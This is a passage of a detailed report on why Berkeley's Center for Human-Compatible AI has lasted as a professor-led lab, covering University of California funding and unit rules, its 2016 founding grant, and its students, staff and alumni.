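# The durability of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as a professor-led lab

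## What the center is and how universities house research groups

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on AI safety, the effort to make AI systems do what people want without causing serious harm. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the group with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder now named Coefficient Giving. CHAI launched on August 29, 2016, according to its *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

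*CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) gives the center's aim as turning AI research in general towards "provably beneficial" systems. "Provably" means that a system's builders must be able to prove it will work, both in situations they expected and in ones they did not. Today's large neural networks fall short of that standard because they come out of a training process and nobody can fully explain how they reach their outputs.

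CHAI is part of Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's umbrella AI lab, and Russell's post is in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS). In June 2026 the group held its tenth annual workshop over four days at a conference center on the California coast. CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

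CHAI has outlasted two Oxford groups in its field, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which closed in 2025. One possible explanation is that CHAI belongs to a technical department and runs much like an ordinary professor's lab, while the Oxford institutes did not. Judging that explanation requires knowing how universities pay for research groups and who can close them.

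### Who pays whom

A university research group is rarely a separate legal entity. The university employs its members and holds its money. A group usually includes four kinds of people, whose pay comes from different sources.

A tenured professor has a permanent academic post that the university can end only for serious cause. A department pays the professor's basic salary, and neither the post nor that salary depends on outside grants, though grants may add summer pay. A professor who wins a grant becomes its principal investigator (PI), the academic who holds the money and is responsible for the work. The University of California's formal research institutes, even large ones, must draw their professors from departments, because UC Regents' *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) gives such institutes no budgeted faculty positions and bars them from conferring professorial titles.

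PhD students may be paid from a professor's grant as research assistants, by the department as teaching assistants, or through a fellowship. Postdocs, who are researchers with a recent PhD on a fixed-term contract, are mostly paid with soft money, meaning time-limited grants or gifts, and their salaries end when that funding does. A department's regular budget covers its own administrators, but usually not a coordinator whom a center hires for itself.

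CHAI mixes these arrangements. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Russell holds a named chair in EECS, and the executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also heads strategic outreach for BAIR. Russell's assistant works at CHAI but is an employee of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit outside the university.

### Gifts, grants and overhead

Outside money comes as either gifts or sponsored awards, and the difference affects how long a group can make it last. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) defines a gift as a voluntary contribution with charitable intent that brings the funder no substantial benefit in return and over which the funder keeps no control. Under a sponsored award, the university promises a deliverable or a set of activities in return for support. Money always counts as a sponsored award if it comes from the US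 federal government or gives the funder intellectual property rights. In other cases, the university weighs signs of a sponsored award, such as a precise scope of work, a fixed period, or a duty to return unspent money.

Private foundations call nearly everything they give a "grant", including money that the university books as a gift, so the funder's label doesn't show how the university classifies the money. This matters for CHAI because in 2023 Russell described its income as gifts from independent donors, while the largest donors in this field announce "grants".

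Sponsored awards typically carry overhead, also called indirect costs, which covers shared expenses such as buildings and administration that are hard to assign to a single project. Research gifts instead carry a one-time fee, which UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, revised 2021) sets at 10.5%. The fee on a $1 million gift is $105,000, which leaves $895,000 for the research. Of the fee, $75,000 goes to the unit that administers the gift, $20,000 to central offices that handle research administration, and $10,000 to funds for future research.

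Small groups benefit greatly from gifts because they are normally irrevocable and often have no end date, so a professor can save some of the money for a year when funding is short. A sponsored award with a fixed period and a return clause does not allow this. However, donors have no obligation to give again, and gifts have no equivalent to the yearly competition of a public grant program.

A research group needs its university's approval to hire, even when it has the money. The professor picks the postdoc or the student, but the university issues the postdoc's contract and the department admits the student. In an institute with its own research staff, the director needs approval for every appointment from a host department, which is the department or faculty that employs the staff and administers the money. For the University of California's formal units, the policy that the UC Academic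 Senate reprints similarly requires specific review and authorization for every permanent position, "regardless of the availability of funds".

### The month a grant ends

Suppose a group's main grant runs out on June 30 and nothing replaces it.

A professor-led lab is built around tenured or tenure-track professors and staffed mostly by their PhD students and postdocs. On July 1 the professor still has the same job, office, teaching and salary, but no longer has grant money for summer pay, travel, computing or new people. The PhD students are still students. Some move to another grant, or to a colleague who has one, and others teach for the department in the fall and do their research more slowly. The postdocs leave when their contracts end, since a department has little reason to keep a researcher whom no grant supports. Any staff paid from the same money also leave, unless another part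 of the university wants them. By winter the lab is smaller and less productive, but it still exists, and a grant the next year can pay for new people.

An interdisciplinary institute, a university unit that hires its own researchers from several fields to work on a theme, is affected differently if its funding runs out in July. Its director may be secure in a permanent post elsewhere in the university, but most of the researchers are on fixed-term contracts that tend to end together. They often have no degree to finish and no department that needs them to teach. Researchers from different fields then look for work in separate job markets. If new funding arrives in December, the director has to recruit a new team, with the host department's consent.

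An institute needs that consent even when it has enough money. If its host stops approving contracts, the institute will lose its staff as their existing contracts expire. A professor's lab faces some of the same risk, but a computer science department that refused to admit PhD students would be giving up a central part of its own work.

Professor-led labs and institutes differ only by degree, since a lab can have many postdocs and a large staff, and an institute's senior people can hold tenure in departments. But a lab depends on one or a few professors, a weakness an institute may not share. If those professors retire, move or lose interest, it may be nobody's job to continue the work.

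### CHAI under the University of California's rules

The University of California has a formal category for research centers, the organized research unit (ORU), and ORUs live under fairly demanding rules. The policy in the UC Academic Senate document took effect in January 2000. A campus that sets up an ORU must commit adequate space and funding to it, and the campus budget provides for core administration, including staff salaries and a stipend for the director. In return the unit must submit to regular scrutiny:

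- A committee should review it every five years or less, and may recommend that it merge or close.
- Every fifteen years it faces a "sunset" review, for which it has to argue for its existence almost as if it were new.
- The director must be a tenured member of the faculty and may serve at most ten years in a row, in all but extraordinary circumstances.
- The campus chancellor decides on closure. The phase-out should normally last no more than a full year after the end of the academic year of the decision.

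Outside money cannot be the only reason to start or continue an organized research unit (ORU). UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Procedures* still include sunset reviews, though a footnote in the University of California's *Research Units* lists the underlying policy as under review.

CHAI is almost certainly not an ORU. The campus organization chart, UC Berkeley's *Vice Chancellor for Research* (2025), lists more than two dozen research units under that office, including the Space Sciences Laboratory and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, but not CHAI or BAIR. This omission is not proof, because a unit that reported to a dean would not appear on the chart.

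The university's definitions also suggest that CHAI is a departmental laboratory rather than an ORU. An ORU has to involve two or more departments. If nearly all the professors in a laboratory come from one department, the university classes it as a departmental laboratory. University of California (2024) kept this definition in the December 2024 edition of its rules. Nearly all the Berkeley professors on CHAI's people page are computer scientists. The exception is a psychologist whom the page still describes as due to join Princeton in July 2018. CHAI has affiliates at other universities, and an earlier page, *About*, called it a "multi-institution research group", but professors at Cornell or Michigan do not make a Berkeley unit interdepartmental. Other campuses have similar rules. UC San Diego, for example, asks for a "clear and compelling case" before it gives ORU status to a unit whose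 members all belong to one division.

The rules allow a group outside the ORU system to be called a "center" if the chancellor approves after consulting the faculty senate. The campus may then attach conditions, such as periodic reviews or an advisory committee. CHAI is probably either one of these "non-ORU centers" or a departmental lab with "center" in its name, but the public evidence does not show which. Neither would be unusual, since the University of California's *Universitywide Research Units Database* once covered over 800 centers, institutes, laboratories and programs, including "non-formal centers and labs."

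CHAI has no claim to the space and core budget that an ORU gets, so it depends more on donors and on the goodwill of EECS and BAIR. But it also avoids an ORU's time limits. As an ORU, it would face a sunset review around 2031, and Russell would have reached the ten-year limit on directors in 2026. Because CHAI's identity rests so heavily on Russell, its founder, the limit on directors might have been harder for it to survive than a bad review.

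### Five things that "lasting" can mean

To call CHAI durable is to make at least five different claims, and a group can pass on some and fail on others.

The weakest sense of durability is that the center's name survives. A live website and a campus address show that it does, but both cost almost nothing to maintain. A workshop for 250 people is better evidence because somebody has to pay for it and organize it.

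Funders' payment records and the university's accounts show whether a group is still receiving money. An award announced in one year may cover the next five, so a group can look well funded long after its last successful application, and a gap between announcements does not necessarily mean a gap in income.

A series of dated rosters is the natural evidence about people, and the right test depends on the kind of group. PhD students are supposed to leave, so it was a sign of a working lab that four of CHAI's finished their degrees in the year to April 2023, as Russell reported. Failing to replace them, or losing the professors, would count as decline. A single undated web page is poor evidence for any of this, as the psychologist's entry shows.

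Publications are evidence that a center is still doing research, especially if the researchers did the work while they were there. Russell counted 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers that year. But papers often come out a year or more after the work is done, so a group that has stopped doing research can keep publishing for a while.

The hardest claim to establish is that the group has kept its original mission. This requires comparing what the founders set out to do with what the members now work on. The call for posters for the 2026 workshop offers a little evidence. It lists provably beneficial AI first and includes formal verification, along with newer subjects such as guardrails for large language models. But the call is addressed to outsiders, so the papers of CHAI's own students and postdocs are a better guide.

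### How often university centers outlive their first funder

Lasting ten years is impressive only if most centers do not. The best available comparison is with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) Engineering Research Centers, which the agency funds for ten or eleven years and then expects to support themselves. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) covers all 33 centers whose NSF funding had ended by January 2010. It draws on a short web questionnaire sent to the directors, which 26 answered, a longer follow-up questionnaire, which 14 of 19 recipients answered, and interviews and emails.

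Of the 33 centers, 27 (82%) were still operating on campus and six had disbanded. One of the six is doubtful, because the paper's own list marks only five centers as disbanded. The sixth seems to be a bioprocess engineering center at MIT that merged into a successor.

The 82% figure also covers both old and recent centers. All six losses came from the first four rounds of awards, whose NSF money had ended by 2000. Those rounds account for 14 of the 33 centers, going by the list, so only eight of the 14 were still running about a decade or more after the money stopped. All 19 later centers were still open, but some had lost their funding only a year or two before. Williams and Lewis were unsure how to explain this pattern. The early centers had often relied on winning a second NSF award, which rarely worked, but they had also had more time to fail.

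Most of the surviving centers shrank. More than 80% of the centers had less money than before. The median budget among the survivors was about $2 million a year, while a few very large centers raised the mean to around $6 million. Faculty numbers fell at 62% of the centers and graduate student numbers at 57%. Most no longer had an education director, and many had handed their administration over to the university. Two of the "active" centers were down to one or two professors. Directors also reported a drift towards short-term applied projects, because industry would pay for those but generally not for fundamental research. In terms of the five senses above, the centers kept their names far more often than their money, people or mission.

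Directors of the disbanded centers attributed the closures to a lack of funds, pressure from universities that wanted fewer centers, a university that broke a promise to share royalties, and an industry that had lost interest in the subject.

Like CHAI, these centers belong to American engineering faculties, where professors have permanent posts and graduate students do much of the work. One of the survivors, an earthquake engineering center, is also at Berkeley. Their funding is less similar to CHAI's. NSF typically supplied a third to a half of a center's income, reduced its support over the last two years, and came to require a business plan for self-sufficiency well before its funding ended. The centers also had industrial members who paid fees. CHAI has no comparable base of paying companies, and a philanthropic funder can leave with less warning. But CHAI is smaller than most of these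 centers were at their height, so it has less to maintain.

I would treat the percentage as a rough estimate, but it suggests that engineering centers normally keep their names for some years after their first funder leaves. CHAI's tenth workshop is therefore not very surprising by itself.

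## The 2016 founding grant and why it went to a professor

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to open CHAI. That year it also gave much smaller sums to two alternatives, an independent nonprofit and an institute with its own research staff. It said it backed Russell mostly for his standing among AI researchers and for the newcomers a university center could attract. Two years earlier, Russell had described the problem that his standing might help solve in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell.

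### Russell's route to AI risk

In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". It left him with the impression that most people in AI had little interest in how major advances would affect the world in the long run, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). By the time of that interview, he sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group that studies threats to human survival.

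Russell gave interviewers several reasons why so few AI researchers studied the risks. The subject had long been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the field that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Many experts took warnings as attacks on their life's work, and most preferred problems that would produce results sooner. But he thought the key obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework, an agreed way to turn the worry into research problems.

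Russell had a modest plan. About a dozen researchers would go on a retreat for a week or two, then take a few years to publish a framework and first results. After that, NSF or DARPA, the US military's research agency, might pay for a full research program. Russell thought government money before then was "conceivable but unlikely". If he was right, somebody else would have to pay for the first few years.

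According to *AI and Uncertainty*, one of Russell's ideas for such a framework came to him on the Paris Metro in 2014. He was on sabbatical, riding to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that people should build AI to support moments like that one. Nobody can write down in advance exactly what makes such a moment valuable, so the machine would have to learn what people want instead of starting from a fixed objective.

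Private funders then supported Russell's work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research, recommended $342,727 for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", as Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, agreed to fund a Cambridge-led AI center with a Berkeley branch led by Russell, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*.

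Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was at first skeptical that AI belonged alongside pandemics as a catastrophic risk, and the Future of Life Institute helped change his mind, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the year. Open Philanthropy had already discussed a possible grant with Russell several times. They then began more concrete talks about a new academic center, and on August 29 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant.

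### The founding investigators and the funder's reasons

Seven professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science, and Tom Griffiths in psychology and cognitive science. The other four were computer scientists, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Selman was one of four people Russell had suggested GiveWell talk to in 2014. Dragan was still an assistant professor and Abbeel an associate professor, but all seven already had faculty jobs, so the grant did not have to create any senior posts.

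The research topics were technical, with some philosophy. One was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the program finds behavior that earns it. In the inverse version, the program observes a person's behavior and infers what reward that person seems to be pursuing. Other topics included goals that depend on terms like "health" and "death", which are hard to define or observe; how to infer the values of people who are inconsistent and can't think everything through; and tradeoffs between different people's interests.

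Open Philanthropy expected the center to help build the field of AI safety. Researchers curious about the subject could learn about it there and might make a career of it, while those already committed could spend more time on it. A well-funded center at a major university might also establish AI safety as part of machine learning and AI. Open Philanthropy was studying how earlier philanthropists had built new fields, and its impression so far was that the successful ones had very often funded new academic centers.

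The remaining reasons were about Russell personally. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks that concerned it most. It also thought Russell communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. Because he had written a standard textbook, he was a good counterexample to the complaint that people who worried about AI lacked technical credentials.

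These reasons favor a professor to different degrees. A respected scientist can lend credibility to a subject from almost any post. Training new researchers is harder outside a university department, because many people who want a research career in AI need a PhD and a nonprofit can't award one. The grant's five-year length also suited a lab of students, since an American computer science PhD takes roughly that long. Open Philanthropy thought long-term support would make it easier for Russell to recruit.

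The other grants that year give some idea of how strong the preference was. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million for AI risk in 2016. CHAI received half, and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, an academic machine learning lab, received $2.4 million. FHI at Oxford got about $2 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit, got $500,000. Nearly three-quarters of the total went to CHAI and the Montreal institute, both university groups in technical AI.

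Open Philanthropy's decisions about MIRI and FHI reflected more than a preference for professors. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, saw a case for giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would signal its mixed opinion. FHI is the more telling comparison because Daniel Dewey, who worked full-time on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, admired its work and recommended it to individual donors. Dewey wanted FHI to keep a variety of funders, which partly explains why Open Philanthropy did not try to meet all its needs. He also noted that FHI struggled to pay for things that academic grants typically underfund, such as personal assistants, outside contractors and staff with fewer formal qualifications.

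### What the grant could pay for

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The table lists the funding he had or hoped for in 2016, using Open Philanthropy's rounded figures for the other funders.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
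| Leverhulme Trust | $1.5 million | 10 years | $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 | Not given | Not given |
| DARPA | $280,000 | Not given | Not given |
| NSF (application only) | $7–10 million | 10 years | $0.7–1 million |

The founding grant averaged $1.11 million a year, which was 56% to 74% of Russell's estimate for the first year and 16% of the later budget. The grant alone would have lasted about two years and nine months at $2 million a year, and less than ten months at $7 million a year.

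Open Philanthropy did not explain the odd total of $5,555,550, but a 10% deduction would leave almost exactly $5 million. The two sides may have agreed on $1 million a year for the center and then added a university charge. Berkeley's fee on research gifts is 10.5%, close to the 10% this would imply.

Russell's three existing grants came to about $2.1 million, but they would not have filled the gap. Open Philanthropy understood that he had already committed most of this money or soon would. Even if all of it had been available, the three grants would have added only roughly $357,000 a year, assuming the Future of Life Institute and DARPA grants each ran for three years. That would have brought the annual total to $1.47 million, just below the bottom of Russell's range for the first year.

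Russell had applied for an NSF Expedition grant, which Open Philanthropy valued at roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Final proposals were not due until January 2017, a decision would take at least a few more months, and the competition was stiff, so Open Philanthropy set the size of its own grant without waiting for the result.

The outcome does not seem to be public, but Russell probably did not win. A ten-year award from 2017 would still have been running in 2023, when he described CHAI's income as gifts, a category that excludes federal money.

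### How far CHAI depended on one funder

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell "would not plan to announce a new Center of this kind" without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide that money soon. This suggests that CHAI would not have existed in 2016 without the grant, or at least would not have had that name and a public launch. UC Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, which makes it less likely that the funder misunderstood Russell's plans.

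Russell's group was working on the center's main topic before CHAI launched. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that, at the launch, Russell said the group's work, with earlier money from the Future of Life Institute, was "already leading to some surprising new ideas". Conn's example was a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work towards the person's goals but only the person knows what they are. The paper was online by June 2016, more than two months before the launch. Abbeel and Dragan were among Russell's co-authors, so three of the center's four Berkeley founders were already publishing together on the topic.

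Without the grant, Berkeley would still have had Russell, his chair, some students and a research idea that was going well. The core work had started on smaller grants. Open Philanthropy's money let Russell take on more people and promise them several years of support, which CHAI needed to grow and become a center. In the launch statement, he said he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs".

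That may help explain how the center could begin so quickly. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in the spring, and CHAI opened at the end of the summer. A new institute would have needed a director and researchers before it could produce anything.

### The forecast that came with the grant

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with written forecasts and made one for CHAI. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good.

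Both conditions had to hold. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for the chance of both to be 50%. If a good reputation was nearly certain, Open Philanthropy gave the spending target about a 50% chance. The target was demanding because the grant averaged little more than half of $2 million a year, so CHAI would have to spend the money early or find more. With an NSF award, the combined funding from Open Philanthropy, Leverhulme and NSF would have been about $1.96 million to $2.26 million a year, close to the target.

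Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a result. Its staff usually mark a forecast as true or false when they consider renewing the grant, and the person who marks it is typically the person who made it (Prieto, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, 2022). They had at least two occasions to check, because Open Philanthropy added $200,000 to the CHAI grant in 2019 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, 2019) and renewed it with a larger one in January 2021 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021). But Prieto gave only totals. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 of them true or false, while another 487 were overdue. A forecast from 2016, when the practice was still experimental, may never have been marked.

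A score would show little about the forecaster anyway. Open Philanthropy uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, the same as a guess.

The condition about reputation seems to have been met. In December 2017, sixteen months after the launch, Dewey wrote in a list of giving suggestions from Open Philanthropy that the NIPS machine learning conference had accepted CHAI's paper *Inverse Reward Design* for an oral presentation. He knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream academics had received better. CHAI's researchers also told him that many applicants to Berkeley's AI PhD program now mentioned safety as a possible research focus. Dewey worked for the funder and relied partly on the center's own account, but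 NIPS chose its talks independently of both. The condition about spending is harder to check without CHAI's accounts for 2018.

### The case for an academic center, and the doubts

The argument for private money was fairly strong in 2016. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the field as risky, new and short of other funders, and argued that philanthropy could move faster than government. Companies had plenty of money for AI, but the profit motive gave them a reason to hurry. The article also argued that high-profile funding would make the subject more respectable, helping people discuss it without jokes about *The Terminator*.

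Open Philanthropy's case for giving the money to a university depended on the belief that AI safety needed more researchers and more acceptance. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk on the funder's strategy, Dewey conceded that growing the field was "not a sure thing", though it did at least provide something to measure. A larger field could spend years on the wrong problems, and academics who win acceptance by publishing what their colleagues like may drift away from the risks the funder cared about.

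Universities are also slow. A student who started in the fall of 2017 would typically finish in 2022 or later, after the founding grant had ended. That is a serious drawback for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a decade. Karnofsky accepted it openly, calling AI risk "a very long-time-horizon cause" and saying that Open Philanthropy could not yet point to any tangible impact. CHAI's early success doesn't show how quickly a new center can train researchers, because it came partly from people who were there before the grant. *Inverse Reward Design* came out soon after the launch, but its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also been the lead author of the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

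The same fact raises a different worry, that the grant would pay for work already under way. Russell had students, collaborators and other funders, and a professor can use a new grant to cover work that an old one was funding. Open Philanthropy partly wanted this, because one of its aims was to let people already in the field spend more time on safety. Judging whether the grant also brought in new people would require knowing how many students would have worked on the subject anyway.

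CHAI grew after the grant. In the 2020–21 academic year it was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation for donors. That is far more than one professor normally supervises, so the grant is unlikely to have only replaced other money. But interest in AI safety was rising everywhere in those years, and some of the growth would probably have come without a center. Founders Pledge relied on the expertise of Open Philanthropy's staff and cited the original grant page for its judgment of Russell, so its recommendation is not an independent assessment of the 2016 decision.

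The grant also tied a new center closely to one person. Open Philanthropy wrote that supporting Russell's work "in general" was likely to be beneficial, a reason that would have applied even if he didn't run a center. The seven other investigators made the center somewhat less dependent on him, but four worked at other universities and could not easily have run a Berkeley lab. Of the three at Berkeley, Griffiths left for Princeton within two years. If Russell had left early, the center would have needed Abbeel or Dragan to run it.

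## Professors, PhD students and staff

CHAI can't admit the PhD students who do most of its research. Students apply to a Berkeley graduate program, usually the one in EECS. According to CHAI's *Work With Us*, applicants may mention the center, but its staff can't review their applications. Individual professors have more influence. Emma Pierson, who recently joined CHAI's faculty, asks people who want to work with her to name her when they apply.

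CHAI has less control over who joins than an institute does, but Berkeley's EECS department recruits PhD students every year, whether or not CHAI has just won a grant. A professor with no money would probably take on fewer students.

### From application to degree

Applicants to EECS submit a personal history statement, a resume and letters of recommendation, according to UC Berkeley's *About the Program* for 2022–23. Some have already worked at CHAI as interns. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a notice on an effective altruism website, offered 12 to 16 weeks of mentored research, paid at $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 remotely. Most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, which helps with a PhD application. At least three of the PhD students on CHAI's people page (Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li) were interns first.

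Every admitted student needs a faculty adviser, a professor who supervises their research. Berkeley's EECS graduate handbook covers both temporary and permanent advisers, which suggests that a student can start before choosing a permanent one. Many CHAI students have two advisers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had three: Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Students can also join the center years into a PhD. Rohin Shah began his at Berkeley in 2014, working on software that writes programs, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year after deciding that AI safety mattered more.

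Two of CHAI's students have outside fellowships, one from a US defense program and one in cooperative AI, so they depend less on the center's donors.

EECS expects a doctorate to take five and a half to six years. CHAI's alumni section gives start and end years for 13 of the 15 former PhD students it lists. Those 13 took about five and a half years on average, with a range of four to seven. After graduating, they left for jobs elsewhere, as nearly all PhD students do.

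### Why a lab can lose people every year

In September 2021 CHAI (2021) congratulated five people on their new roles. Hadfield-Menell had become an assistant professor at MIT, and Thanard Kurutach was joining the self-driving car company Cruise. Karthika Mohan, a postdoc, was becoming an assistant professor at Oregon State. One research engineer was moving to Google, and another was starting a master's degree in Zurich. According to the people page, two other PhD students graduated that year, and the director of strategic research and partnerships left.

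Four of the eight people to be replaced at CHAI were students finishing their degrees, and the ordinary admissions round could supply their successors. The center itself had to replace only the postdoc, the two engineers and the director, whereas an institute would have had to fill all eight jobs. CHAI was already recruiting postdocs that summer, when Russell (2021), in *Postdoc fellowships available at Berkeley*, told colleagues about a new set of research fellowships.

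Turnover like this is harmless only if enough new students arrive. CHAI lists 20 PhD students. If each stays five and a half years, CHAI needs three or four new students a year to maintain that number.

The listed students' start dates suggest a lower intake. Three began in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025, an average of 2.6 a year, which is enough to sustain about 14 students. Russell counted four students finishing and only two joining in 2022–23, which is consistent with a decline.

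Even 20 is probably too high. Seven of the students began in 2019 or 2020, so by the fall of 2026 they had been at Berkeley for at least six years. Some may still be writing a thesis, but more likely CHAI has not updated their entries. Without those seven, 13 students remain, plus any newcomers CHAI has yet to add.

Founders Pledge put the number of PhD students at 25 to 30 in 2020–21. That count may have included students whom CHAI funded but did not list, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, CHAI probably trains fewer PhD students now than it did five years ago, perhaps around half as many. The professor-led lab model makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but it does not prevent a slow decline like this one.

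### The rest of the people page

Only five of the ten professors in the faculty section have posts in EECS. The others are at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Another 30 people are affiliates, mostly professors in fields from philosophy to economics who have their own jobs and research groups.

Three staff members run the center. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, has a Harvard PhD in computer vision and spent much of his career building companies, one of which Amazon bought. He also heads strategic outreach for BAIR, the larger lab. If BAIR covers part of his salary, CHAI has an experienced manager for less than the full cost. Sarah Otis is assistant director, and the third staff member is Russell's assistant.

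Six people are listed as researchers, ranking between the students and the professors. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist and former Associated Press editor, studies recommender systems, the software that picks what people see in a news or social media feed. Stray has a research engineer, Ian Baker, and so in effect leads a small team without being a professor. Andrew Critch is a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time running a company.

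The seven research fellows are mainly postdocs. According to *CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)*, the fellowship lasts two years and can be renewed for a third. Fellows may also teach, lead collaborations and advise junior researchers.

These researchers and fellows are in much the same position as the staff of an institute. UC Berkeley's *University of California, Berkeley Jobs* (2025) lists a 12-month CHAI post, advertised in September 2025, with any extension depending on performance and funding. In January 2026 the university advertised another one-year post, for an assistant research scientist on $124,200 to $156,000 (*University of California, Berkeley Jobs*, 2026). At those salaries, the $1.11 million a year from the founding grant would have paid for seven or eight scientists, before benefits, and nobody else. PhD students are cheaper, and the department shares the cost of those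 who teach.

In the 2025 advertisement, the university describes CHAI as a research group "based in" EECS, which fits the definition of a departmental laboratory better than that of an interdepartmental unit.

### Where the PhD graduates went

CHAI's alumni section includes 15 former PhD students, and at least three more belong there. Russell's 2023 report listed Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad among the year's graduates, but neither is on the alumni list, and Rashidinejad appears among the research fellows. Scott Emmons, who did a PhD with Russell, is listed under affiliates. The table gives the employers that CHAI lists, except for Bajcsy and Rashidinejad, whose employers come from the 2023 report.

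| Type of employer | In the alumni section | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton) | Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| AI companies | Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) | Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind) |
| Safety nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) | |
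| Other firms | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | |
| Postdoc | | Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley AI Research) |

With the three additions, 11 of the 18 went to AI companies (six) or AI safety nonprofits (five), and four took faculty jobs. Among the 18, Gleave founded and runs FAR.AI, a safety research group, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

CHAI deserves only part of the credit for some of these careers. All three professors in its alumni section started their PhDs in 2012 or 2013, well before the center opened, and Sadigh finished within about a year of the launch. Shah and Gilbert also started before 2016. Their careers show that Russell and his colleagues could train researchers, which Open Philanthropy already believed when it made the grant. Later graduates, such as Gleave, Milli and Toyer, are better evidence about the center itself.

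CHAI's former postdocs have done at least as well in the academic job market. Of the three in the alumni section, two became assistant professors, Mohan at Oregon State and Erdem Biyik at the University of Southern California. The third, Alex Turner, went to Google DeepMind after being a CHAI intern and then a research fellow.

Some entries are out of date. Chan's describes a PhD in progress alongside the job at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, so Chan, one of the 15 "former" students, may not have graduated when CHAI wrote it. Filan's biography also describes a current student. Shah has moved to a more senior post since CHAI last edited the page. *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, a profile on FAR.AI's website, gives his current post at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.) Kurutach's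 entry may also be out of date, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Affiliates have moved as well. CHAI still describes Brandie Nonnecke as a Berkeley policy researcher, but ARI, an AI policy group, lists her as its senior policy director. The table is fairly reliable on where people went after CHAI, but less reliable on where they are now.

### Professors with jobs in industry

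Students are expected to leave, but CHAI's founding faculty has also shrunk. Tom Griffiths moved to Princeton early on, and Joseph Halpern of Cornell has died. The two Berkeley computer scientists who founded the center with Russell have both taken major jobs at AI companies.

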